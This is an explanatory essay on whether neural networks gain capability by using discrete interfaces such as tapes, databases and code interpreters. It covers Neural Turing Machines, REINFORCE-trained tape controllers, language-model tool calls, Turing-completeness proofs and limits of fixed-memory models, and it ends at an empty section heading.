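# Do neural networks gain capabilities by learning to use discrete interfaces such as memories, databases and programs?

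## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A neural network uses a large set of numerical parameters to turn inputs into outputs, and training adjusts those parameters until the outputs are good enough. On its own, a network has only its parameters and internal state to work with. Engineers can also connect it to an external system, such as a block of memory cells, a database, a search engine or a program interpreter. Some of the network's outputs then serve as commands to that system, and the results come back as inputs. Current language models search the web and run code in this way.

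In *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines* (2015), Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever made an early general case for connecting neural networks to external interfaces. A network with an external memory had just learned tasks that earlier methods could not solve, and they attributed its power to the memory. They generalised from this one success, arguing that machine learning models "become significantly more powerful" if they can learn to interact with interfaces such as memories, databases, search engines and theorem verifiers (programs that check formal proofs). They noted that many of the interfaces people already use are discrete. A search engine, for example, takes one definite query and cannot take a blend of 70% of one query and 30% of another. The usual way of training networks does not work through a discrete interface, so they proposed reinforcement learning, which is learning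 from trial and reward.

Zaremba and Sutskever extrapolated from one memory to interfaces in general, and they hedged the claim with "it appears". Their experiments covered only tapes, on which small networks learned to copy and reverse sequences but not to add long numbers.

### Controllers and interfaces

Zaremba and Sutskever divided every system of this sort into a controller and its interfaces. The controller is a neural network that sends commands to the interfaces and reads their replies. It is the only part that learns, and each interface offers the same operations before and after training. In their system, the interfaces were an input tape, a memory tape and an output tape, each a row of cells with a movable head. At each step, the controller could move the input and memory heads one cell left or right or leave them in place, but it could only advance the output head or leave it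 in place. Any improvement during training is therefore in the controller, though the new skill may be useless without the tapes.

The memory tape was only partly discrete, because its cells held real numbers. The controller learned what to write in them through ordinary gradient training, and reinforcement learning trained only the movement of the heads.

*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) describes a continuous design that joins a controller to a memory matrix of 128 rows with 20 numbers in each. At each step the controller gives every row a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. A read returns the weighted average of the rows. A write fades each row in proportion to its weight, then adds new content in the same proportion. The controller can set the weights by content, comparing a key with every row, or by location, shifting the previous weights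 to neighbouring rows. Because these operations are all smooth, gradient descent can train the whole machine from examples of inputs and correct outputs.

### Soft and hard addressing

Take a memory of three cells that hold 10, 20 and 90, and suppose the task calls for the middle one. The controller gives the cells weights of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. Soft addressing returns the weighted average:

0.05 × 10 + 0.90 × 20 + 0.05 × 90 = 23

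The soft read returns 23, a value that no cell holds. The last cell has only a twentieth of the weight, yet it raises the answer by 3.5. Hard addressing by the largest weight returns exactly 20. A controller can also treat the weights as probabilities and sample one cell, which returns 20 nine times in ten and otherwise 10 or 90. Ten sampled reads in a row are all correct with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To raise that probability above 90%, the controller has to put 0.99 of the weight on the right cell each time. Sharper weights also make soft reads more accurate. The Neural Turing Machine can raise its weights to a power and rescale them, and squaring the weights here reduces the answer from 23 to about 20.2.

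Gradient descent relies on how much the output changes when a weight changes slightly. In the soft read, shifting 0.01 of weight from the middle cell to the last raises the result by 0.01 × (90 − 20) = 0.7. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for tracing such effects through a network, then relates this change to the controller's parameters. Under hard addressing, the same shift has no effect, because the middle cell still has the largest weight and the read still returns 20. The output stays the same until two weights tie, at which point it jumps. A zero slope gives training no direction in which to change the parameters. Sampling has a similar problem, because a small change in a probability alters how often a cell is drawn but not the number that any one draw returns.

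Zaremba and Sutskever avoided this problem by using REINFORCE, a learning rule from 1992. The controller samples a sequence of commands *a*, collects a total reward *R*, and then makes those commands more likely in proportion to the reward. The gradient of the expected reward is the average of *R* × ∇ log *p*(*a*), where *p*(*a*) is the probability that the controller gave to the sequence and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the controller's parameters. The formula doesn't require a derivative of the interface, so the rule works with a tape or a search engine. But the gradient estimates are noisy, because a single reward doesn't show which of the many commands led to it. Zaremba and Sutskever found several noise-reducing techniques crucial even for their simple tasks.

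Their other argument for discrete interfaces was speed. A soft read multiplies every cell by its weight, so doubling the memory doubles the work. A tape head has three possible moves whether the tape has 35 cells or a million. Hard reads aren't always faster, though. A tape head needs many moves to reach a distant cell, and a hard read that scores every cell to find the best match saves no work.

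A memory can also be fast without giving up gradients. *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (Rae, Hunt and colleagues, 2016) reports that one training pass of a Neural Turing Machine with a million cells took 12 seconds, while the paper's own design took 7 milliseconds. That design uses a search index to find matching cells, typically four or eight, and averages only those. Gradients flow through the average but not through the index that selects the cells, so the design is something of a hybrid. It saves time by accessing few cells, and a discrete interface is only one way to do that.

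### How a language model issues a tool call

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. To give it an interface, developers describe the available tools in its input and write ordinary software to act on its output. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives the example of a question about the weather in Paris. The input contains the question and a description of a tool named get_weather, which takes a location. The model first produces a short structured text that names get_weather and gives Paris as the location. The developer's software reads that text, looks up the weather and appends the result, 25 degrees, to the model's input. The model then continues from the longer input and either writes its reply or issues another call. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's equivalent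 guide to the Claude models.

In the terminology of 2015, the language model is the controller and the weather service is a discrete interface. The model outputs one string, and no gradient flows back through the service. But the reply arrives as text, which the model reads through attention, a soft weighted average of the kind described above. A current system with tools therefore combines a discrete interface with a continuous read of the reply.

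OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that the company first trained on text and then trained to use a web browser, a Python interpreter and functions that developers define. The second stage also prepared them to run without those tools, so researchers can compare the same network with and without its interfaces.

### Three senses of "more capable"

An interface can make a problem solvable in principle, make it solvable with practical resources, or provide a solution that the network actually learns in training. People who argue about tools often confuse these effects.

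Possibility in principle ignores time, memory size and the number of attempts. The tape model of Zaremba and Sutskever is Turing complete, so it could carry out any computation given the right parameters, unlimited tape and unlimited steps. But recurrent networks, whose internal state carries over from step to step, already had that property in theory. Graves and colleagues acknowledged this but still added a memory, because "what is possible in principle is not always what is simple in practice". Possibility in principle is an even weaker standard for language models. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, work with the "support" of a model, the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. Standard networks give every token some probability, however small, so nearly any short answer is in the support of nearly any model. Lin and Xu therefore also use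 a stricter version, which counts only outputs above a chosen probability threshold.

Lin and Xu call a strategy feasible under a token budget if the model has some chance of carrying it out in a text that fits the budget, counting the prompt, the tool calls and the replies. Their simplest example is checking each of ten million numbers. A Python loop does this in a few dozen tokens, however many numbers there are. Carrying out the same procedure in words takes tokens in proportion to the count, which here is far more than any model can take in. The gain belongs to the model and interpreter together, since the network itself has not changed.

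A limit on tool calls can matter as much as a limit on tokens. On *MathConstraint* (2026), a benchmark of 329 combinatorial problems, Claude 4.6 Sonnet solved 18.5% without tools and 70.5% with Python. Cutting the limit from eight rounds of tool use to four lowered models' scores by up to 37 percentage points. Sonnet also ran without extended reasoning, so part of its gain may have replaced reasoning it could have done in text. The definition of capability extension therefore needs to include a limit. An interface extends a network's capability if it lets the network solve a problem that the same network could not solve without it under a stated limit on attempts, tokens or time.

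Training may never find a solution, even one that fits the budget. Zaremba and Sutskever conceded that their Turing-complete model was "not very powerful because it is very difficult to train". Reinforcement learning is especially prone to this problem because, as *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) explains, it can reinforce only those correct solutions that the model samples. Training also affects how reliably a model uses a particular interface. Anthropic reports that Claude is more reliable at calling tools whose exact format appeared in its training than at calling custom tools that do the same job. The company gives no figures, but if it is right, a controller can benefit more from one interface than from another with identical capabilities.

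### Pass@k and length generalisation

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a model with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues, including Sutskever and Zaremba, used pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) to evaluate Codex, a model that writes programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

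To estimate pass@k without bias, they drew n attempts, counted the c correct ones, and worked out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. With four attempts and one success, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or one half.

Someone or something still has to recognise the right answer among the k attempts. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result when an oracle that knows the tests chooses the attempt. With a hundred attempts per problem, a further-trained version of Codex produced at least one working program on 77.5% of problems. Choosing the attempt to which the model gave the highest average log-probability yielded a working program on only 44.5%. A test suite or a theorem verifier is such an oracle, and it is also an interface. Attaching one can make occasional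 success dependable without making the network any better at producing answers.

High values of k can also overstate a model's ability. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Pass@k* that pass@k tends to 1 as k grows whenever p is above zero. On one set of probability problems, the test answers took only 30 different values, and a model with no special training on the task scored 1 after 8,192 attempts. They propose Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of attempts are correct. For example, one model might get every problem right half the time, while another always solves half the problems and never the rest. With one attempt, both score 50%. With many attempts, the first approaches 100% and the second stays at 50%. On Cover@τ with a threshold of 80%, the first scores zero and the second still scores 50%.

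Length generalisation means correct performance on problems longer than any in training. It helps distinguish a general procedure from a habit that fits the training examples. The Neural Turing Machine of Graves and colleagues learned to copy sequences of up to 20 items, then copied sequences of 50 with very few mistakes. At 120 items, it duplicated one, which shifted every later item out of place. An ordinary recurrent network failed on sequences only slightly longer than 20. Even a perfect copying procedure would have failed on long enough sequences, because the Neural Turing Machine's memory had only 128 rows.

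### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | Possible in principle | Feasible within a budget | Learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Conclusive for the idealised model in the theorem | Conclusive where the theorem counts steps or tokens | Usually nothing, because most theorems leave out the training method |
| Small networks that start from scratch | A success proves possibility at that size; a failure proves little | Costs at toy scale | Strong evidence, because the experimenter controls all the training data |
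| Discrete and continuous memory side by side | Little | Direct comparison of time and storage | Which kind of memory training handles better |
| Training experiments on language models | Little | Gains under a fixed limit on tokens or calls | Whether further training adds skill, though earlier training on code may have supplied much of it |
| Current systems with and without tools | Little | Direct measurement, valid for the limits in the test | The finished skill, but not which part of training produced it |

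Most of these comparisons are between networks with and without an interface, so a gain shows only that some outside resource helped. To attribute the gain to discreteness, an experimenter has to give the same controller a continuous memory with the same contents and compare the two. Zaremba and Sutskever ran no such comparison and called this the main drawback of their experiments. They also recognized that the comparison is hard to arrange because the interface partly determines how hard the task is. For example, reversing a sequence requires a memory unless the controller can move its input head backwards, which makes the task easy.

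## Proofs of what outside memory, programs and databases make possible

The Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in the 1930s, is the usual standard for what a machine can compute in principle. It has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of cells. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell, and a fixed table determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which state it enters next. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine from a description on its tape. A system is Turing complete if it can also imitate any Turing machine, given enough memory and time. According to the Church–Turing thesis, no mechanical procedure can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot.

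Without its tape, a Turing machine is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. A network with B bits of internal state is also a finite automaton, because it has at most 2ᴮ states. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the limit with a task in which the machine reads a string of n bits, a separator and a second string of n bits, and has to output whether the strings match. If the machine has fewer than 2ⁿ states, two different first strings, u and w, must leave it in the same state, because there are 2ⁿ possible first strings. When u follows as the second string, the machine gives the same output in both cases, so one output is wrong, because u matches u but not w.

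Comparing ten-bit strings therefore takes at least 1,024 states, and comparing hundred-bit strings takes about 10³⁰. With a tape, one fixed-size controller can handle every length. It marks a bit, compares it with the corresponding bit beyond the separator, and goes back for the next. Even without a tape, though, these large state counts require little memory, because n bits can represent 2ⁿ states. A network with a million bits of state could in principle compare strings of nearly a million bits.

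### A language model that runs a universal Turing machine

Schuurmans (2023) pointed out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a language model is a finite automaton if it reads inputs of limited length and always gives the same output for the same input. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, for example, there are finitely many possible inputs, so a huge table could list the output for each. He proved that adding an outside memory lets one existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, compute more than a finite automaton can, without any change to its weights.

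The proof uses U₁₅,₂, a universal Turing machine with 15 states, named A to O, and the symbols 0 and 1. The outside memory is a dictionary, a store that maps names to values. It holds the contents of each tape cell, the position of the head and the current instruction. Each state of the Turing machine has its own prompt, which opens with worked examples of the notation. Suppose the machine is in state A, the head is at cell 42, and the cell contains a 0. One step then runs as follows:

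1. The software fetches the prompt for state A and inserts the symbol from cell 42.
2. The prompt gives the model a default result (write 0, move right, go to state B) and an exception in case the symbol is 1 (write 1, move right, stay in state A).
3. The model outputs the default result, because the symbol is 0.
4. The software parses this output, writes 0 in cell 42, changes the head position to 43 and makes the prompt for state B the next instruction.

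The loop stops when the machine is in state J and reads a 1.

If the model gives the right output for every combination of state and symbol, each pass through the loop matches one step of U₁₅,₂, so by induction a run of any length matches. There are 30 combinations, but state F does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 prompts to check. Schuurmans ran all 29 with the model always choosing its most probable token, and every output was right. This part of the proof tests one model with one set of prompts, so any other model would need its own 29 checks. Some models he tried failed, and he couldn't get reliable outputs from prompts that used "if-then-else" instead of a plain "if-then".

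The model does little of the work. In almost every cycle it picks one of two ready-made strings, while the software stores the tape, finds the right cell, keeps track of the head and switches the prompts. To preempt the objection that the software might be doing the real computing, Schuurmans restricted it to operations a finite automaton can perform, such as matching patterns and adding 1 to a number. This ensures that the software isn't a universal computer by itself, but the language model still isn't essential, since a table with 29 entries could replace it without making the system less universal. The added power comes from a dictionary that can grow without limit.

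In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) described the 2023 result as "weakened by the use of external control mechanisms". They removed the dictionary and the parsers and used the model's own text as the memory. The model reads a short window at the front of the text and appends its output to the end, then the window moves by one symbol. The text works as a queue, so every symbol at the end eventually reaches the front. This procedure is a Lag system, a model of computation from 1963 known to be Turing complete. They constructed a Lag system with 2,027 rules that simulates U₁₅,₂, and found a single prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly. Ordinary decoding doesn't move a window from the start of a long text, so this still requires some outside machinery, but that machinery makes no decisions.

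An unlimited memory can therefore be a separate device or a text that keeps growing. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and repeated the demonstration with a Llama 4 model. They then obtained the same result from untrained networks with random weights. They kept these networks frozen and trained only an encoder and a decoder, which translate between the symbols of the rules and the network's inputs and outputs. The random networks applied all 1,857 rules if they were above a minimum size, which depended on the architecture. The encoder and decoder were trained on those same rules, so they may account for much of the result.

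Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a language model easier to program but doesn't extend what it can compute. A leading language model and a network with random weights are both Turing complete, so Turing completeness is weak evidence of capability.

### Why a discrete tool is not enough

Zubić and colleagues prove that a slightly larger controller can replace any tool that has a fixed number of internal states and fixed sets of commands and replies. The larger controller keeps track of the tool's state along with its own and produces the same outputs. For a tool with 1,000 states, this takes ten more bits plus a small constant. The tool may still save time, but it doesn't enlarge the class of problems that such controllers can solve.

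An endless tape enlarges what a model can compute. A small controller can simulate any Turing machine if it can read a cell, write a symbol and move one cell left or right. To run the universal Turing machine U₁₅,₂, the controller has to remember one of 15 states, one of two symbols, and whether it is about to read, write, move or print. That is 120 combinations, or about seven bits. Zubić and colleagues also build the controller as a one-layer state space model whose transition matrices contain only zeros and ones. They stress that the computation still needs working memory, which is now on the tape. They don't classify every tool, and a stack or a counter may fall between the two cases.

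The thousand-state tool and the endless tape are both discrete interfaces, because each takes one definite command at a time. The tape's extra power must therefore come from its unlimited memory. Every real tool is finite, like the thousand-state tool. A network with another 64 billion bits of state could absorb a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, but building one to avoid using a laptop would be impractical. The practical value of a tool depends on what it saves at a given size, which a theorem about unlimited memory doesn't measure.

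### Answers that outgrow a fixed memory

*To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to models that people train in practice. Its first theorem concerns fixed-memory models, such as recurrent networks and the state space model Mamba. These models are attractive for long texts because the work and memory per token don't increase with length. The theorem covers their performance on tasks whose range of answers keeps growing, such as adding longer numbers, sorting longer lists or fixing more lines of code.

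Long-form generation is defined using a share α between 0 and 1. A task qualifies if the smallest set of answers that covers a share α of the cases of size n grows without limit as n increases. By the theorem, every fixed-memory model has a problem size beyond which it gets at least a share 1 − α of the cases wrong, even if it can write any amount of reasoning first and even if it can make one tool call.

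The proof relies on the model's state just before it starts its answer. Anything the model has read, written or received from the tool by then can affect the answer only through that state. A model with |S| possible states therefore has at most |S| starting points for its answer. If the task has more than |S| likely answers, some inputs with different correct answers must share a starting point.

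A model with 20 bits of state can be in at most 2²⁰ different states when it starts to copy a random string. A 30-bit string has 2³⁰ equally likely values, so the model copies it correctly at most 2²⁰/2³⁰ of the time, or about once in a thousand. Each additional bit in the string halves that limit. The theorem allows perfect copying of a 20-bit string. Real models have much larger states, so the theorem shows that they can't copy strings of unlimited length, but not that they will fail at the lengths people need.

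Written reasoning doesn't help because a fixed-memory model can't look back at what it wrote. A single tool call also fails. If a program sorts a long list and returns the result, the model has to read the whole sorted list before it writes the first item, and a long enough list won't fit in its memory. The theorem covers only answers that the model writes out itself, so it doesn't apply to a command that saves the sorted list straight to a file.

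By calling the tool repeatedly, the model can fetch one item, write it and fetch the next. The second theorem of Malach and colleagues covers a tool whose memory initially holds the input. The model can read or write the memory cell under a pointer and move the pointer left or right. For any long-form task that a Turing machine can compute, there is training data from which a simple algorithm learns to use this tool on problems longer than those in training. For any chosen error rate and confidence level, some training length and number of examples are enough to achieve both on all longer problems.

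Malach and colleagues construct the data by taking a Turing machine that already solves the task and recording its run on each example as a trace. Each step of the trace contains the machine's state as a written "thought", a read command, the tool's reply, a write command and a move. The learner searches the traces for each pair of state and symbol and stores what came next in a table. Because the number of pairs is finite, enough examples will include all the pairs that matter. A longer problem then only requires more steps with the same table.

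A modest number of examples is enough for a small machine. If M is the number of pairs, the proof uses M × ln(M/δ)/ε traces at each training length, where ε controls the error and δ is the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. A machine with 15 states and two symbols has 30 pairs. With ε and δ both at 1%, the formula gives about 24,000 traces per length, which is enough to keep the error below 2%. The theorem doesn't specify in advance how long the training problems must be, because a rare pair may appear only in long ones.

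The theorem depends heavily on these assumptions. Someone has to know an algorithm for the task before training starts, and the traces show every step of it. The learner is a form of string matching, which Malach and colleagues compare to an n-gram model, a simple table of which words follow which. They believe that a similar result holds for gradient descent on a simple recurrent network, but they don't prove it. In their experiments, networks trained by gradient descent did generalise to much longer problems. The theorem also puts no limit on the number of tool calls. They call these tasks "computationally tractable", but their definition only requires that a Turing machine eventually finishes.

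Malach and colleagues summarise the two theorems by calling repeated tool use both necessary and sufficient, but it is necessary only for models with fixed memory. A transformer with full attention keeps a record of every token in its text, so its memory grows as it writes. It can write intermediate results into its text and consult them later, much as a Turing machine uses its tape. Malach and colleagues cite earlier theory showing that a transformer can in principle solve any tractable problem this way. But the total computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times the computation.

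For a transformer, an outside memory therefore mainly saves computation. The contrast with fixed-memory models weakens once the text reaches the transformer's context limit. A transformer whose attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens is a fixed-memory model by Malach and colleagues' definition, so the first theorem applies fully to it.

### Answers that a model cannot guess or afford to write out

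The argument for giving a transformer tools must be based on something other than a fixed memory. Lin and Xu give two arguments, one about probability and one about the length of the text.

The argument about probability uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that returns a random string of m bits for each new query and the same string if the query is repeated. A model with access to the oracle calls it once and copies the reply, while a model without access has to guess the string and is therefore 2ᵐ times less likely to produce the same solution. Lin and Xu choose a threshold between these two probabilities, so that the solution's probability exceeds it only when the model has the tool.

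A 20-bit answer has 1,048,576 possible values, so a single guess is right about once in a million times. The chance that at least one of 256 guesses is right is about 0.02%, and reaching a 50% chance takes about 727,000 guesses, while the model with the oracle needs one call.

This gap comes entirely from access to information, because the oracle's replies are random and a model cannot work them out by reasoning. The proof would also work with a 20-bit number in a sealed envelope that only one of the models may open. It is a sound argument for interfaces that supply outside information, such as search engines and databases.

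The random oracle argument is a weak one for a Python interpreter, the tool in Lin and Xu's experiments. The output of an ordinary calculation follows from the code and its inputs, so a model could work it out in text if it had enough tokens and made no mistakes. Lin and Xu describe the random oracle as an idealisation of cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256. But SHA-256 is a published procedure, and a model that knows it could in principle carry it out in text. An interpreter does the calculation more reliably and with fewer tokens, but it supplies no new information.

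Lin and Xu also claim that a model loses nothing by gaining the tool, since it can always choose not to call it. This shows that a model with the tool can keep every earlier solution, but not that a trained model will. If training makes tool calls habitual, some plain-text solutions will become less likely and may fall below the threshold.

The argument about length does apply to the interpreter, because a short program can replace a written calculation that would exceed the token budget. But the theorem is stated as if there were one problem size at which the text-only model falls short under every token budget. This can't be right, because a large enough budget fits the whole calculation for any fixed size. The proof fixes the budget first, then chooses a problem too large for it.

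Suppose each step takes ten tokens to write out. A budget of 100,000 tokens then allows 10,000 steps, so a problem with 20,000 steps doesn't fit. A budget of a million tokens is enough for that problem, but not for one with 200,000 steps. A larger context therefore raises the limit but doesn't remove it. This corrected version is weaker than the published statement, but it still supports the claim that an interpreter extends what a model can do within a budget.

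The program also has to stay short as the problem grows. In one of Lin and Xu's examples, a single call to a numerical library solves a system of linear equations with 1,000 unknowns. Their table lists this program as taking a constant few tokens. But such a system has a million coefficients, and the prompt and tool calls also count towards the token budget. If the coefficients have to appear in either, both models exceed a budget of a million tokens. The program needs few tokens only if the coefficients come from a file or a short formula.

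Another difficulty is that Lin and Xu compare methods rather than answers. They count two solutions as equivalent only if they use the same core algorithm. For example, a program can add the whole numbers from 1 to ten million in a loop, which a text-only model can't write out within any ordinary budget. But the model can use the formula n(n + 1)/2 to reach 50,000,005,000,000 in one line. Under Lin and Xu's definition, the loop is still beyond the text-only model, even though the model can solve the problem. To prove capability extension in the sense used here, they would have to show that no short method exists, which they don't attempt.

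The token budget also doesn't count running time. A loop with 2¹⁰⁰ steps takes only a few tokens to write but would never finish on a real computer. The argument is therefore most convincing for problems that have a short description, need many steps, have no known shortcut and finish quickly on a computer. Many practical calculations meet these conditions.

### Counting the facts that fit in a network

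*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on how many facts a network can recall from its weights alone. Each fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Thierry de Sienne", "birthplace" and "Germany". The network needs a different setting of its weights for every possible collection of facts. With P parameters of b bits each, it has at most 2ᵇᴾ settings, so the number of possible collections can't exceed 2ᵇᴾ. The number of parameters therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of facts.

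In their synthetic biographies, for example, each person has one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. That makes about 2.5 billion possible combinations, so each biography takes 31.2 bits to store. Storing a million people's biographies takes 31.2 million bits, which would fit in about 2 million parameters if the network used all 16 bits of each. Houliston and colleagues cite experiments in which language models stored only about two bits per parameter. At that rate, a million people would require about 16 million parameters, and 8 billion people about 125 billion.

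The bound assumes that the facts are independent and that the network must be able to store any collection of them. Real facts have patterns. If members of a family usually share an address, a network can store the address once and apply it to all of them. The network then needs fewer parameters, but the number still grows with the amount of information that can't be predicted from the patterns.

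With a database, the number of parameters no longer depends on the number of people. Houliston and colleagues construct a transformer with at most eight layers that answers a question in these steps:

1. It recognises the attribute from the fixed opening words of the question, such as "Where was".
2. It writes the fixed opening of a database query for that attribute.
3. It copies the name from the question into the query, token by token.
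4. It copies the value that the database returns into a fixed answer sentence.

The network doesn't need to store any facts about Thierry de Sienne, because it copies every name the same way. If someone adds a million people to the database, the same network can answer questions about them. The written proof covers the steps up to the finished query, and Houliston and colleagues say that similar arguments apply to the answer.

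The construction assumes that every question follows a template, that its opening words identify the attribute, and that the database returns the correct value for every well-formed query. Questions also have a maximum length, so the number of possible names is finite, although extremely large. The scheme fails if two people have the same name. The size of the network depends on the number of attributes, and the bound on its parameters grows with the square of that number. Lookup therefore has the clearest advantage when there are many names and only a few kinds of question.

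The 2026 conference version has the broader title *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*, but the proof covers only factual recall. *T1* (2025) extends the idea to arithmetic, arguing that a small model with a tool for checking sums doesn't need to memorise a table of them. The argument is stronger for birthplaces than for sums, because a stranger's birthplace can't be deduced, whereas addition follows a rule that fits in a small network.

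Using a database changes where the information is stored and how the network accesses it, but the database still has to store all 31.2 bits for each person. The counting argument also doesn't require the database to be discrete. With a continuous memory large enough to hold every fact, the weights wouldn't have to store the facts either.

### Whether training finds these solutions

Each proof shows that a suitable network, prompt or table exists, but does not show that ordinary training would find it. Schuurmans did no training and adjusted his prompts by hand until they worked. Malach and colleagues did analyse a learner, but it copies a known algorithm from complete traces. Houliston and colleagues say a model "can learn" a set of facts if some setting of its weights gives the right answers, and they note that this definition leaves out the difficulty of training.

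The same gap affects the argument of Lin and Xu. They build on a theorem by Wu and colleagues that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers can't produce a solution to which the original model gave zero probability. A tool partly avoids this restriction because its reply can contain text that the model would never have produced. But the model still has to write the call that triggers the reply. If a useful call consists of ten tokens and the untrained model gives each the right value with a probability of 10%, the whole call appears once in ten billion attempts. Training would almost never sample this call and so could not reward it, even though its probability is above zero.

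## Small networks trained to operate tapes and call subroutines

Early experiments on whether training finds such rare commands used small networks that started from random weights. The controller in Zaremba and Sutskever's tape machine was an LSTM, a recurrent network whose internal cells can hold a value for many steps. At each step it received the current input symbol, the contents of the current memory cell and a record of its last commands. It then produced five outputs: a move for the input head, a move for the memory head, a decision whether to write on the output tape, new contents for the memory cell, and a prediction of the next output symbol.

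REINFORCE trained the two moves and the decision to write, while backpropagation trained the memory contents and the predictions. The reward for each written symbol was the logarithm of the probability the controller had given to the correct symbol. This was 0 for a probability of 1 and negative for anything lower (about −0.69 for 0.5), so a controller could have avoided negative rewards by writing nothing. The software therefore forced it to write when it had only just enough steps left for the remaining symbols.

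### Why the REINFORCE gradient is noisy

With p(a) as the probability of a command sequence a and R(a) as its total reward, the expected reward is

J = Σ p(a) R(a)

where the sum covers all possible sequences. Because ∇ log p(a) equals ∇p(a)/p(a), the gradient is

∇J = Σ ∇p(a) R(a) = Σ p(a) ∇ log p(a) R(a)

The last sum is the average that REINFORCE estimates from sampled runs. This version assumes that the parameters affect the reward only through the commands. In the tape machine, the parameters also affect the reward through the memory contents and predictions, which adds a second term, Σ p(a) ∇R(a). Ordinary backpropagation along each sampled run gives that term, so both learning rules follow from the same objective.

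The estimate is correct on average, but single samples can be badly wrong. Suppose a controller moves left or right with equal probability, and one parameter makes "right" more likely. With the usual logistic formula, ∇ log p is +0.5 for "right" and −0.5 for "left". If "right" earns −10 and "left" earns −11, sampling "right" gives a gradient of −5 and sampling "left" gives +5.5. The average is +0.25, which correctly makes "right" more likely. But half the samples give a gradient with the wrong sign, and every sample's gradient is at least twenty times the average in magnitude.

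Subtracting a number b, called a baseline, from every reward removes much of this noise. It leaves the average gradient unchanged because Σ p(a) ∇ log p(a) is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. With b = −10.5 in the example, "right" gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and "left" gives −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25, so every sample equals the average gradient.

On real problems, the baseline must vary with the input, because even good commands earn a low reward when the problem is hard. Zaremba and Sutskever trained a second LSTM to predict the reward, and had it read the whole input tape first so that its prediction could reflect the problem's difficulty. They also credited each command only with the rewards that came after it, because a command cannot affect earlier rewards. Some noise remains, because a late reward still counts towards every command before it.

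### What the tape machine learned

Zaremba and Sutskever tested two controllers on five tasks. The second controller had built-in paths for copying a symbol directly from the input to the memory or the output, and from the memory to the output, so it only had to learn when to use them.

| Task | Example | LSTM controller | Controller with copying paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 70483 → 70483 | Solved | Solved |
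| DuplicatedInput | 777444 → 74 | Solved | Solved |
| Reverse | 4152 → 2514 | Failed | Solved |
| RepeatCopy | 2, then 70 → 7070 | Failed | Solved |
| ForwardReverse | 4152 → 2514, with an input head that cannot move back | Failed | Solved |

The copying paths suit these five tasks because the tasks only rearrange symbols. Zaremba and Sutskever called the change a drawback because it would not help with many other problems.

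ForwardReverse is the only one of the five that requires the memory tape. A correct run on 4152 works as follows:

1. The input head starts on the 4. The controller stores the 4 in the current memory cell, writes no output and moves both heads forward.
2. It does the same with the 1, the 5 and the 2.
3. The input head reaches the end marker, and the controller moves the memory head back to the cell that holds the 2.
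4. The controller writes 2 on the output tape and moves the memory head back again. It continues with 5, 1 and 4.
5. It writes an end symbol.

REINFORCE has to find only the head movements and the steps at which to write, but the search is still large. If the input head can stay or advance, the controller has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations of commands at each step. The run takes about ten steps, so there are 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, possible command sequences. An input with one symbol takes four steps, so there are only about 21,000.

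This is why Zaremba and Sutskever needed a curriculum, a training schedule that moves from easy problems to harder ones. Without one, the machine solved only sequences of about five symbols. They drew 65% of the problems from around the current level of difficulty, 25% from any level up to about the current one, and 10% from the full range. The level rose by one whenever the controller got fewer than 20% of the symbols wrong, but no sooner than 100 updates after the last rise, because faster rises made learning collapse. Drawing 10% of the problems from the full range was also important.

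The machine either solved a task within 20,000 training updates or never solved it. Adding long numbers and sorting were too hard, although on sorting the machine reached what Zaremba and Sutskever called reasonable performance, using an improvised method that relied heavily on the LSTM's internal state. It also failed at RepeatCopy when the input head could only move forward, and in the trace of one failed run the memory head moved at random. ForwardReverse is therefore the only clear evidence that the controller learned to use its external memory, and the copying paths helped it do so.

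Graves and colleagues' network with continuous memory had already learned to sort short lists by priority, but it used a different controller and received its input differently. *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory* (2016) later reported a network that learned to sort from input-output examples and then sorted much longer sequences. Its memory is a binary tree, so the number of steps to reach a cell grows only with the logarithm of the memory's size, which makes sorting easier than with a tape head that moves one cell at a time.

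### Better search and better controllers

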